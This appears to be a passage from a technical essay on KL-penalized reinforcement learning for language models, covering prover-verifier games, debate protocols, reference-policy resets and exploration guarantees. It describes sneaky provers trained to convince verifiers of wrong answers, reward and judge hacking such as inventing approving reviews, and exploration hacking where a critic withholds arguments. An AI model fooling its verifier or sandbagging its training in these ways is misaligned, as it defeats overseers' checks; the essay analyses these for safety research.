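Suppose the starting model solves a problem 40% of the time, and the verifier accepts 80% of its correct solutions and 20% of its wrong ones. Convincing correct solutions then make up 32% of its output, so the helpful role requires a KL divergence of 1.1 nats from the starting model. Convincing wrong ones make up 12%, so the sneaky role requires 2.1 nats. Of those 2.1 nats, 0.5 come from being wrong and 1.6 from fooling the verifier. The next table shows what happens if later verifiers accept fewer wrong solutions and just as many correct ones.

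| Wrong solutions accepted | KL for the helpful role | KL for the sneaky role |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.1 nats | 2.1 nats |
| 1% | 1.1 nats | 5.1 nats |
| 0.01% | 1.1 nats | 9.7 nats |

Retraining the verifier thus means the sneaky prover must diverge further from the prior to deceive it, even though the prior and the KL penalty are unchanged. In the last row, only about one solution in 17,000 is both convincing and wrong, so the sneaky prover will rarely sample one for training to reinforce. Since the KL coefficient was small, this scarcity probably limited the sneaky prover more than the penalty did.

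The KL divergence each role requires depends on the problem. It takes 4.6 nats just to be wrong if the starting model is right 99% of the time, and the same amount to be correct if the model is right 1% of the time. The sneaky prompt may also make wrong solutions more common before training begins, which would reduce the divergence the sneaky role requires.

The actual reward only approximates conditioning on these events. The batch average rises as the prover improves, and a solution that counted as convincing early in a round may fall below the average later, so the target distribution moves during training even though the verifier stays fixed within a round.

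A second reward gave −2, lower than any verifier score, to any solution that didn't fit the role, and gave every other solution its verifier score. The sneaky prover then quickly learned to produce wrong solutions, which is the easy part in the example, and learned more slowly to make them convincing. The two roles also developed such different styles that a very small classifier could tell them apart throughout training. A verifier can therefore learn to recognize the sneaky style instead of looking for errors.

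With the main reward, the two roles' styles were easy to tell apart at the end of the first round but almost indistinguishable by the end of the last. Both roles used the same initial model as their reference policy, so a stronger KL penalty might have kept their styles closer together.

Kirchner and colleagues also tried a version without roles, in which the prover earned only the verifier's score. The pretrained model is then conditioned only on its output being convincing, as it is for a proposer arguing before a judge. Optimizing against an early verifier drove the prover's accuracy below 20%. Later verifiers generally took longer to exploit, but the pilot study found no significant improvement in how well people could check the solutions.

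### Verifiers that were too small or too large

Training went similarly when the verifier had between a thousandth and about a sixtieth of the prover's compute. With a ten-thousandth, training became unstable and produced weak provers with poor legibility. One prover, given a problem about a father's age, repeatedly wrote that it would introduce useful notation, and finally gave the answer as 385 dollars. Kirchner and colleagues suspect that such a small verifier can't check the solutions at all. Its approval would then be almost no evidence of correctness, and optimizing for it would mostly reward irrelevant features of the text.

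*Trust but Verify* (2026) describes a similar limit for a frozen verifier. The verifier's verdicts fell to near chance on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions, because it lacked the necessary knowledge. It did much better on graduate-level chemistry and physics questions, where it had enough knowledge to challenge the prover over many rounds.

Training failed differently when the verifier was as large as the prover. The provers became accurate but hard to follow, and the verifier didn't grow more robust from round to round. Kirchner and colleagues suggest that a sneaky prover can more easily simulate the mistakes of a verifier so similar to itself. A large verifier may also be able to follow solutions that people can't, in which case training the prover to convince it would do little to make the solutions clearer. The researchers tuned their settings mainly for a verifier with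 a thousandth of the prover's compute, so poor settings may explain some of the failures at other sizes.

*DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025) gives a related reason to keep the two players separate. Its proof generator also trains against a learned verifier. When asked to write a proof and assess it in one response, the generator tended to call the proof correct, and it assessed the proof less rigorously than the separate verifier did. Training therefore rewarded the generator for admitting errors.

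### Why checkability cost accuracy

Under the main reward, a correct solution that scores below average earns −1, the same as a wrong one. If the starting model's best chance of solving a hard problem is a long, disorderly search, the verifier may reject the search, and the prover then gets no credit for the right answer. The prover also reasons in the text it submits, so making that text easy to check restricts how it can reason. Sharing weights with the sneaky prover may reduce accuracy further, and the helpful prover did get worse toward the end of each round.

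Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, prove that any limit on language drift lowers the highest reward a policy can reach when only the final answer counts. They define drift as KL(human, policy), averaged over text that people would write. The highest-reward policy always gives the answer most likely to be correct, so it puts zero probability on other answers that people sometimes give, which makes its drift infinite. Loosening the limit slightly always allows a slightly higher reward.

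The theorem doesn't show that the tradeoff is large. If people solve a problem 40% of the time, a policy that solves it 99% of the time can have a drift of only 2.1 nats while writing correct solutions in the same proportions as people do. Such a policy would be entirely readable, so the 20-point loss in the prover-verifier game needs some other explanation.

Sullivan and Koller's experiments suggest that the effect of reinforcement learning on readability depends on the starting model. They trained three models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters on GSM8K, either by reinforcement learning on final answers or by supervised fine-tuning on worked solutions. Other models then tried to guess each trained model's answer from part of its reasoning. For Llama and Gemma, which could solve almost none of the problems beforehand, reinforcement learning left the reasoning harder to follow than fine-tuning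 did. For Qwen, the reasoning was about as easy to follow after either method. Qwen could already solve many of the problems, and about two-thirds of its improvement came from learning to stop after giving an answer. Reinforcement learning may do little damage to readability when the starting model already writes good solutions, although three small models are weak evidence.

Larger models show a mild form of the same tension. In *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026) collected about 84,000 reasoning traces from 12 open models and gave partial traces to two weaker models to finish. More accurate models tended to produce less helpful traces, with a correlation of −0.39. GPT-OSS-120B was the most accurate but ranked eleventh for helpfulness. Kimi-K2-Thinking was an exception, ranking first for helpfulness while also being among the most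 accurate.

### A translator for a fixed solver

Kirchner and colleagues suggested letting one model solve the problem by any method and training another to rewrite the result as a clear proof. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, published in February 2026, tried this. The researchers first trained a solver, Llama-2-7b-chat, only to give correct answers, then froze it. A separate translator, which started from the original Llama-2-7b-chat, saw the problem and the solver's work. In its faithful role, it had to write a convincing proof of the solver's answer. In its sneaky role, it also saw the true answer and had to argue convincingly for a different one. The verifier was the smaller Qwen2-1.5B. Translators and verifiers restarted from their base models in each of eight rounds, and the translator was trained with a KL penalty of β = 0.001.

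The translator needs much less KL than an ordinary prover because its prompt already contains an answer, and the KL penalty compares it with the reference policy under that same prompt. Suppose the untrained model solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts and a fifth of its correct solutions are easy to check. A prover that always writes correct, checkable solutions needs a KL of log 5,000, or 8.5 nats. If the untrained model copies a given answer 90% of the time and a fifth of those copies are checkable, a translator that always writes checkable copies needs 1.7 nats.

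The solver still has to use the 6.9 nats for finding the right answer, but its work doesn't need to be readable. A developer can therefore let the solver move far from the base model and keep the translator close.

| Model | Accuracy on 1,024 test problems |
|---|---|
| Untrained model | 9.6% |
| Ordinary prover-verifier game | 22.3% |
| Solver trained for correctness | 57.0% |
| Solver with faithful translator | 56.9% |

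The translator preserved the solver's answer 99.8% of the time, so the combined system was almost exactly as accurate as the solver. This removes the accuracy loss almost by design, but it is much less certain whether the proofs became easier to check. The researchers report that the proofs generally became shorter and more structured, but they did no human study.

One of their examples raises doubts. A library lends 42 books one day and three times as many the next, and the problem is to find the total. In the proof from round 8, the translator calculates 126 for the second day and then gives the answer as 168 without writing out the addition. The sneaky translator writes nearly the same steps and answers 126. A person would have to do the missing addition to tell which proof is right.

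The comparison with the ordinary game is also uneven. The ordinary prover had no chance to reason before writing its proof, and the researchers acknowledge that this may be another main cause of its low accuracy. They stopped its training after four rounds, when the sneaky prover could no longer catch up.

A faithful translator also has to argue for the solver's answer when it is wrong, as it was on 43% of the test problems. These proofs are as misleading as sneaky ones. The training reward discourages very convincing proofs of wrong answers, but it penalizes even more heavily those that are less convincing than average. For a wrong answer, the translator therefore earns the most reward with a proof that is barely more convincing than average.

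### Prover-estimator debate

All these games need known answers to train the verifier. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* proposes a game for questions where a person can check only small parts of an argument. The prover answers the question and splits its argument into subclaims. An estimator gives each subclaim a probability of being true. The prover then picks a subclaim, predicts whether its probability is too high or too low, and splits that subclaim in turn. The last claim is small enough for a person to judge. In each round, the prover gains if the estimator's earlier probability was off in the predicted direction and loses if it was off in the other direction. The estimator's reward is the opposite.

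Suppose a dishonest prover wants to pass off the product of two enormous primes as a prime number. It divides the possible factors into ten ranges and claims that no range contains one. Both players can use a fast test to learn that the number isn't prime, but neither can find a factor. In earlier forms of debate, the opponent had to identify the false claim and would usually guess wrong. The estimator can instead give each range a 10% chance of containing the factor. The prover doesn't know where the factor is either, so it can't exploit the small errors in those probabilities.

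The paper guarantees that the prover answers correctly with probability above 1 − 5ε in an equilibrium where the prover commits to a strategy first and the estimator then responds as well as it can. Here ε is a small upper bound on how often the paper's conditions may fail.

One condition is that arguments are stable. An argument has a stability of ρ if, whenever each subclaim is wrong with probability at most e, the conclusion changes with probability at most ρe. If two-thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works, the claim that most studies support it has ρ = 4. A proof that needs all of its 20 steps has ρ = 20, because an error in any step breaks it. Without stability, an honest prover may lose, but the estimator can still defeat a dishonest one on average. The July 2026 version of the paper corrects an error in the main theorem caused by an earlier definition of stability.

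The guarantee doesn't account for a KL penalty, and even a small one could matter. If the argument can be d levels deep, the theorem guarantees an always-correct prover only about 1/ρ^(d+1) more reward than an always-wrong one. With ρ = 4 and d = 3, that is 0.004, although the reward from the final round alone can be as high as 1. If the actual advantage is no larger than 0.004, training with β = 0.1 multiplies the odds of honest play by only 1.04, while training with β = 0.001 multiplies them by 50. Training with a typical penalty could therefore produce a prover about as honest as the starting model, even though the rules give honest play more reward.

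### Training a prover and estimator with small models

In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained Llama models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters on this protocol, using multiple-choice questions about passages several thousand words long. The prover and estimator began as separate copies of the same model. GPT-5-mini and Gemini Flash 2.0 stood in for the person who judges the final claim, and the verdict was a majority vote over several checks.

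The estimator trained every iteration to bring its probabilities closer to those verdicts. The prover trained every fifth iteration, using GRPO with a KL penalty toward the base model. The main run used the smallest model and lasted at most 100 iterations, so its prover had about 20 updates. The largest model took four days to complete 120 iterations.

Neither player improved much. The smallest model's estimator stayed at about 60% accuracy. Its prover's average reward remained mostly negative, while the larger models' provers stayed near zero. In one debate from the 3-billion-parameter model, the subclaims had little to do with the claims they were meant to support, and the estimator gave each a probability near 50%.

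In Guan and Hou's experiments, the smallest prover's incoherent subclaims probably came from the base model. The prover's KL divergence from that model stayed almost flat, and Guan and Hou acknowledge that it behaved much like an untrained policy, so it hadn't learned to exploit anything. This explanation fits their measurements and is simpler than their conclusion that the agents converged on degenerate strategies, either exploiting the estimator's weaknesses or settling into play that reveals nothing.

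The experiment therefore gives little evidence about the equilibrium guarantee. The theory assumes a well-calibrated estimator, stable arguments and players that respond well to each other, and the runs had none of these. Guan and Hou agree that the result doesn't refute the theory, but they attribute the failure to a structural mismatch between the game's incentives and gradient-based training, not just to scale. With so few updates, weak models and noisy rewards, it is hard to rule out that scale alone caused the failure.

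They recommend training the estimator first on clear, well-formed subclaims, then freezing it while the prover learns. They also suggest trying a stricter KL penalty for stability when joint training resumes, but the prover had barely changed under the existing penalty, and a stricter one would let it learn even less.

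## Reasoning models trained far from their starting distribution

Guan and Hou's prover received about 20 updates and barely moved from its base model. Developers train reasoning models, which write long chains of thought before answering, for much longer. DeepSeek's paper *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a run of 10,400 steps that began from a base model without supervised fine-tuning. A program rewarded correct answers and the requested format. Accuracy on AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition problems, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

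Researchers disagree about whether such training gives a model new abilities or only reweights what it could already write. The rise in accuracy doesn't settle this, because if the base model had solved every problem 15.6% of the time, reaching 77.9% could have taken as little as one nat of KL divergence.

### Giving the starting model more attempts

A better test is to give the starting model many attempts. Pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in k samples, also gives a rough idea of KL divergence. If a model solves a problem once in k attempts on average, it has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in k samples, and conditioning it on success gives a KL divergence of log k nats. That is 5.5 nats for k = 256 and 9.0 for k = 8,192.

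Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared models before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The trained models did better on a single attempt, but the starting models overtook them when given tens or hundreds of attempts. On one mathematics benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter starting model led by about 9 percentage points at 128 attempts.

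The researchers also trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on 2,000 mathematics problems, without a KL penalty, and tested it at several points.

| Training steps | Training problems, 1 attempt | Training problems, 256 attempts | New problems, 1 attempt | New problems, 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
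| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

In another comparison, a starting model solved 23 of the 30 AIME problems at least once. Its trained version solved 19 of those 23 and no others. On a sample of programming problems, a trained model solved 20, and its starting model had solved all but one of those.

Wrong reasoning sometimes leads to the right answer, which could inflate the starting models' scores. Yue and colleagues therefore read the solutions to the hardest grade-school math problems that the starting model had solved. For 24 of the 25 problems, at least one solution used valid reasoning.

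### Losses that conditioning doesn't predict

Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *The Invisible Leash?*, prove that exact reweighting can't lower pass@k. With rewards of 0 and 1, reweighting never makes a correct solution less likely, so the model is no less likely to solve any problem. Yet in Yue and colleagues' run, pass@256 on the training problems fell from 67.2% to 64.3%.

The trained models' successes fit the Bayesian reading because the starting models could already produce nearly all of them. But the losses don't fit it and suggest that training missed the target distribution.

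One possible cause is that a model uses the same weights for every problem. *Learning Dynamics in RL Post-Training for Language Models* (Tomihari, 2026) found that models often represent different texts in similar ways. As a result, part of each update also makes a rewarded token more likely in unrelated contexts, which raises the model's confidence in what it already tends to write. On a hard problem, this could make the usual wrong answer more likely and a rare correct one less likely. Yue and colleagues tried to restore the lost variety by sampling the trained model more randomly, but it still fell behind the starting model at large k.

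### Longer training runs

ProRL, a 2025 project by Mingjie Liu and colleagues at NVIDIA, is the best-known evidence that reinforcement learning can give a model new abilities. According to *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (2026), they argue that prolonged training lets the model solve some problems that the starting model could not solve even with extensive sampling.

*Scaling Up RL* (NVIDIA, 2025) describes a closely related recipe. NVIDIA started from a 1.5-billion-parameter model that already wrote coherent chains of thought and trained it in eight successive runs, using roughly 16,000 GPU-hours. The training data contained about 136,000 problems in mathematics, programming, science, logic puzzles and instruction following. The paper reports single-attempt gains of 14.7% on mathematics and 54.8% on logic puzzles. Some of the puzzle gain came from better formatting,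 because the starting model often put its answers in the wrong kind of marker.

Wu and colleagues, four of whom also worked on ProRL, retested its models with up to 16,384 attempts per question. They accepted the starting model's answer formats so that formatting would not count as ability. The second version of ProRL solved 48 questions that the starting model never solved, but failed every attempt at 175 that the starting model did solve. Both models solved another 2,388. A model that can rarely solve a question may miss it in every sample by chance, but chance alone would almost never produce a split as uneven as 48 to 175.

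The results varied by task. On a graph-coloring puzzle, training raised single-attempt success from 12% to 96%, but the starting and trained models both reached 100% with 2,048 attempts. On a puzzle about counting animals' legs, the trained model's success rate was 28% on one attempt, compared with 4% for the starting model, but with 1,024 attempts it was 30%, compared with 40%. The best evidence for ProRL's claim comes from three other puzzles, where the trained model kept its lead at the largest number of attempts tested.

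Even a long series of failures doesn't rule out reweighting. After 8,192 failed attempts, the starting model's success rate could still be as high as one in 2,700, at 95% confidence. At that rate, making success certain would take a large but finite update of 7.9 nats.

### Results from 2026

Later studies mostly find that training makes existing abilities more reliable. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 grade-school problems that a small Qwen model got right only after training. The starting model solved all 29 when given 64 attempts at each. The paper attributed most of the benefit of short training to formatting but found a modest improvement in reasoning after longer training.

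*What Outcome RL Buys* (2026) points out that a model may score badly because it runs out of tokens before answering. It counts a gain as new knowledge only if the starting model finishes all eight of its samples and gets every one wrong. This test is lenient because a model that solves a problem 5% of the time will still fail eight times in a row 66% of the time. Even so, the paper's subtitle describes the benefits as "Finishing, Reliability, Rarely Reach".

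The dispute is partly about definitions. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) counts an ability as new only if the starting model would never show it, however many samples were drawn. Almost no ability could meet that standard when samples come from the model's full distribution, because, as Wu and colleagues note, a language model gives every possible text some probability. In practice, researchers have to choose how rare a behavior must be before they call it absent. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) considers the debate unresolved and suggests that new behavior is most likely near the edge of what the starting model can do.

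### Reaching a rare behavior in steps

Best-of-N draws every sample from the starting model. Reinforcement learning changes the model and then samples again, so it can find behavior that the starting model would almost never produce.

Suppose a hard problem requires three unfamiliar techniques in succession. The starting model uses the first in one of every 1,000 attempts, and after each technique it goes on to the next with the same probability. It therefore writes the full solution once in a billion attempts, and best-of-1,000 sampling could raise this to at most one in a million.

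Now suppose each technique earns a third of the reward. The first technique appears after about 1,000 attempts and earns more than usual, so training reinforces it. Once the model uses it almost every time, the first and second techniques appear together about once in 1,000 attempts instead of once in a million. The model can then find the third in the same way. Finding all three takes roughly 3,000 attempts, plus the training needed for the model to use each one consistently.

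Learning the three techniques in steps takes much less search than learning them all at once, but the final KL divergence from the starting model is the same. Each technique adds 6.9 nats, and the three add up to the 20.7 nats needed to make a one-in-a-billion solution certain.

The steps help only if each one earns more reward than the last. NVIDIA's programming reward met this condition because it was the fraction of tests that a program passed. If only the complete solution earns reward, the first technique alone earns none, so training does not reinforce it. GRPO, the algorithm used in most of these runs, gets no training signal from a problem when every attempt at it fails. DeepSeek's run made 16 attempts per problem. At that rate, a solution that appears once in 1,000 attempts turns up in 1.6% of groups of 16, and one that appears once in a billion attempts almost never turns up.

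Easier problems can supply the missing steps. A model might learn the first technique on a problem that needs only that technique, then use it on harder ones. Reweighting each prompt separately can't do this, because it carries nothing from one problem to another.

Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, built such a sequence deliberately. In each of three rounds, they sampled the current model 256 times per problem to find problems near the limit of its ability, fine-tuned it on a teacher's solutions to 20 of them, and then continued with reinforcement learning. Across five starting models, average pass@256 rose by 9.8 percentage points, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5. The teacher provided steps that the model hadn't found, so the result doesn't show that reinforcement learning alone would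 have found them.

Yuan and Xie (2026), in *Breaking the Capability Ceiling of LLM Post-Training by Reintroducing Markov States*, give a theoretical reason for the difficulty. They cite a 2025 result by Foster and colleagues on the number of samples needed to get close to the optimum of the KL-penalized objective. Up to a constant, the number is at least the smaller of

C and exp(R/β),

where C is the largest factor by which the target distribution raises any output's probability, and R is the maximum reward. For rewards between 0 and R, C is never the larger of the two. In the example of the three techniques, C would be close to a billion if the target distribution nearly always used all three.

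That doesn't contradict the estimate of 3,000 attempts, because the hardest problems in a class determine a lower bound of this kind, and partial credit makes the example much easier than those. The bound allows for learning in steps, but it means that a developer can't count on the steps being there.

Yuan and Xie also argue that part of the ceiling comes from how models receive information. A language model solving a puzzle usually sees the full history of its moves. They instead showed a 4-billion-parameter model the current position after each move and trained it with the same algorithm. Success rose from 2.5% to 76.1% on Sokoban, a box-pushing game, and from 0.2% to 75.0% on Futoshiki, a number puzzle. A low score after reinforcement learning may therefore reflect a poor setup as well as a weak starting model.

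### What resetting the reference does

Suppose the developer trains the model in the three-technique example with β = 0.1. Only 0.002% of attempts in the target distribution use all three techniques, and further training toward the same target can't raise that figure. The developer can instead make the trained model the new reference policy and train again with the same β. The table shows the result if every round reaches its optimum.

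| Round | Uses all three techniques | KL from that round's reference (nats) | KL from the original model (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.002% | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| 2 | 17% | 3.0 | 7.0 |
| 3 | 95% | 1.6 | 20.2 |
| 4 | 99.8% | 0.04 | 20.7 |

No round moves the model more than 3 nats from its current reference, and the four rounds' divergences sum to 4.7 nats, but the final model is 20.7 nats from the original. A developer who tracks only the divergence within each round would badly underestimate how far the model has moved. With enough resets, the penalty doesn't limit how far the model can move from the original. Keeping the original reference and lowering β to 0.033 would give the same target as three rounds, so resets are one of several ways to weaken the prior.

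DeepSeek replaced its reference policy every 400 steps, so its run had 26 stages. Its penalty coefficient was 0.001, so even without a reset, a reward of 1 would offset the penalty for 1,000 nats of divergence from the reference policy. NVIDIA used a coefficient of 0.0001. Both companies used a form of the penalty whose gradient, as Tang and Munos showed, is that of the reversed divergence, so the exponential formula describes these runs only loosely.

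According to *Scaling Up RL*, a fixed reference eventually holds a model back, because the KL term grows until it dominates the objective. It may seem odd that such a small coefficient could matter. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey, gives the penalty's effect on each token as

β · (π₀/π − 1).

If the trained model writes a token that it has made 10,000 times rarer than in the reference policy, GRPO's KL penalty for that token is about 1 at β = 0.0001, which is comparable to the effect of a typical reward.

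NVIDIA reset the reference when test scores dropped or stopped improving. After the first reset, scores kept rising with the other settings unchanged. However, NVIDIA also cleared the optimizer's state at each reset and sometimes changed the data or the reward at later ones, so the runs don't isolate the effect of changing the reference. *On the Design of KL-Regularized Policy Gradient Algorithms for LLM Reasoning* (2025) updates the reference automatically, either after a set number of steps or when the average KL per token passes a threshold. Under the second rule, the software responds to a large divergence by moving the reference instead of pulling the model back.

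### Training without a penalty

Some recipes have no KL penalty. *Scaling Up RL* names DAPO, DeepCoder, VAPO and the Skywork reasoning models as projects that, by mid-2025, had argued for removing it. Their reason was that a model naturally moves away from its starting point as it learns to write long chains of thought. Yue and colleagues also left it out, to avoid constraining what the model could learn.

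To keep training stable, these recipes instead limit how much one update can change a token's probability, and they skip problems on which every attempt succeeds or every attempt fails. These methods control how fast the model changes, but not how far it can move from its starting distribution over the whole of training.

NVIDIA kept a small KL penalty because output diversity collapsed early without some countermeasure. Its researchers think dropping the penalty suits base models better than models that already reason well. Yue and colleagues, who started from a base model, found that a coefficient of 0.001 left single-attempt accuracy about the same but made pass@128 much lower. The formula predicts the opposite, since a penalty toward the starting model should preserve rare solutions. No one has compared the two kinds of starting model with the same coefficient.

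An answer checker also removes one of the main reasons for a KL penalty, since it makes fewer mistakes than a learned reward model. DeepSeek used learned rewards for only the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in its final training stage, because longer use led to reward hacking. A debate judge is more like a learned reward model than an answer checker.

### Why unpenalized training can stay close

A model trained without a KL penalty can still stay close to its starting distribution. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained a 3-billion-parameter language model on mathematics, science and tool use, and a larger robotics model on picking up a can. Reinforcement learning without a KL penalty improved the new skill with almost no loss on unrelated tests, while supervised fine-tuning caused much more forgetting for the same improvement.

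Forgetting depended closely on KL(π₀, π), measured on the new task. It explained 96% of the variation in forgetting in a small image-recognition experiment and 71% in the language models. Methods that learned from the model's own current outputs moved less from π₀ than methods that learned from fixed examples, whether or not they also used wrong answers as negative examples. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) likewise attributes the reduced forgetting to training on the model's own outputs rather than to KL regularization.

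Shenfeld and colleagues' image task shows why. The model sees a handwritten digit and is correct if it answers with any digit of the same parity. Suppose that for one even digit the model initially answers "4" 40% of the time, "8" 10% of the time and an odd number otherwise. Reinforcing correct answers leads toward "4" 80% of the time and "8" 20%, a KL divergence of 0.69 nats from the initial distribution. Training on supervised examples that always say "8" would reach the same accuracy with a divergence of 2.3 nats.

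For yes-or-no rewards, the paper proves under idealized conditions that reinforcement learning converges to the always-successful policy with the smallest KL divergence from the starting model. If the model can represent every distribution, that policy is the starting model conditioned on success. The proof assumes that mixtures of allowed policies are also allowed, which isn't generally true of neural networks.

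This tendency only affects which policy training finds among those that succeed equally often. If bluffs win 90% of debates and honest arguments win 60%, a debater trained without a penalty is still rewarded for switching to bluffing, however rare bluffs were at the start. Even the nearest successful policy can be far from the starting model, as with the one-in-a-billion solution, where it is 20.7 nats away.

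### Exploration guarantees for debate

Buhl and colleagues ask for an exploration guarantee to show that debate training has reached the global equilibrium. This guarantee is evidence that a model isn't missing substantial reward from strategies it never tried. They are especially concerned about exploration hacking, in which a model avoids a strategy so that training can't reinforce it. For example, a critic might always withhold an argument to keep people from learning about it.

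Training can therefore find an honest winning argument only if the starting policy samples it often enough, or if training can reach it through steps that each raise the win rate. Debate may provide such steps better than an answer checker. When a judge votes eight times, an argument that wins one more vote earns more reward even if it still loses the debate. Against an opponent of similar strength, small improvements also raise the win rate, which may be why DORA could learn Diplomacy starting from random play.

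The same steps can lead to judge hacking. A proposer might first add one approving remark to its solution and later learn to write a whole imaginary review.

A tight KL penalty conflicts with the guarantee. Let π be the optimum of the penalized objective against a fixed opponent, and let π′ be any other policy. Since π has the higher penalized score,

reward(π′) − reward(π) ≤ β · [KL(π′, π₀) − KL(π, π₀)].

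The trained policy's reward can thus fall short of the other policy's by up to β times the other policy's KL divergence. At β = 0.1, this limit is 2.07 for an argument with a starting probability of one in a billion, which is more than the full range of a win rate (0 to 1). To guarantee that the debater gives up at most one percentage point of win rate by not using such an argument, β would have to be about 0.0005. A penalty that small would also barely discourage a rare bluff.

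The KL penalty can also preserve exploration hacking. If the starting critic has learned to avoid a damaging argument, the penalty reduces its reward for making that argument. Removing the penalty wouldn't be enough to solve this, because training can't reinforce an argument the critic never makes.

Buhl and colleagues say they don't yet know how to obtain exploration guarantees. One of their early ideas is to draw many samples from a trusted model and estimate how much further exploration could increase reward. A thousand samples would reveal arguments that the trusted model makes about once in 1,000 attempts, but probably not arguments that depend on several rare steps. Another is to freeze one debater and keep training its opponent. If the frozen debater's reward hardly falls, that is some evidence that neither side was holding back a much stronger strategy, though the opponent's training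 could also miss rare arguments.

Resetting the reference policy would loosen the KL penalty gradually, but NVIDIA timed its resets by checking scores on problems with known answers. In debates on questions whose answers nobody can check, a rising win rate could come from better arguments or from a more effective way to fool the judge. Each reset would then make whichever behavior the model had learned part of the next reference policy.
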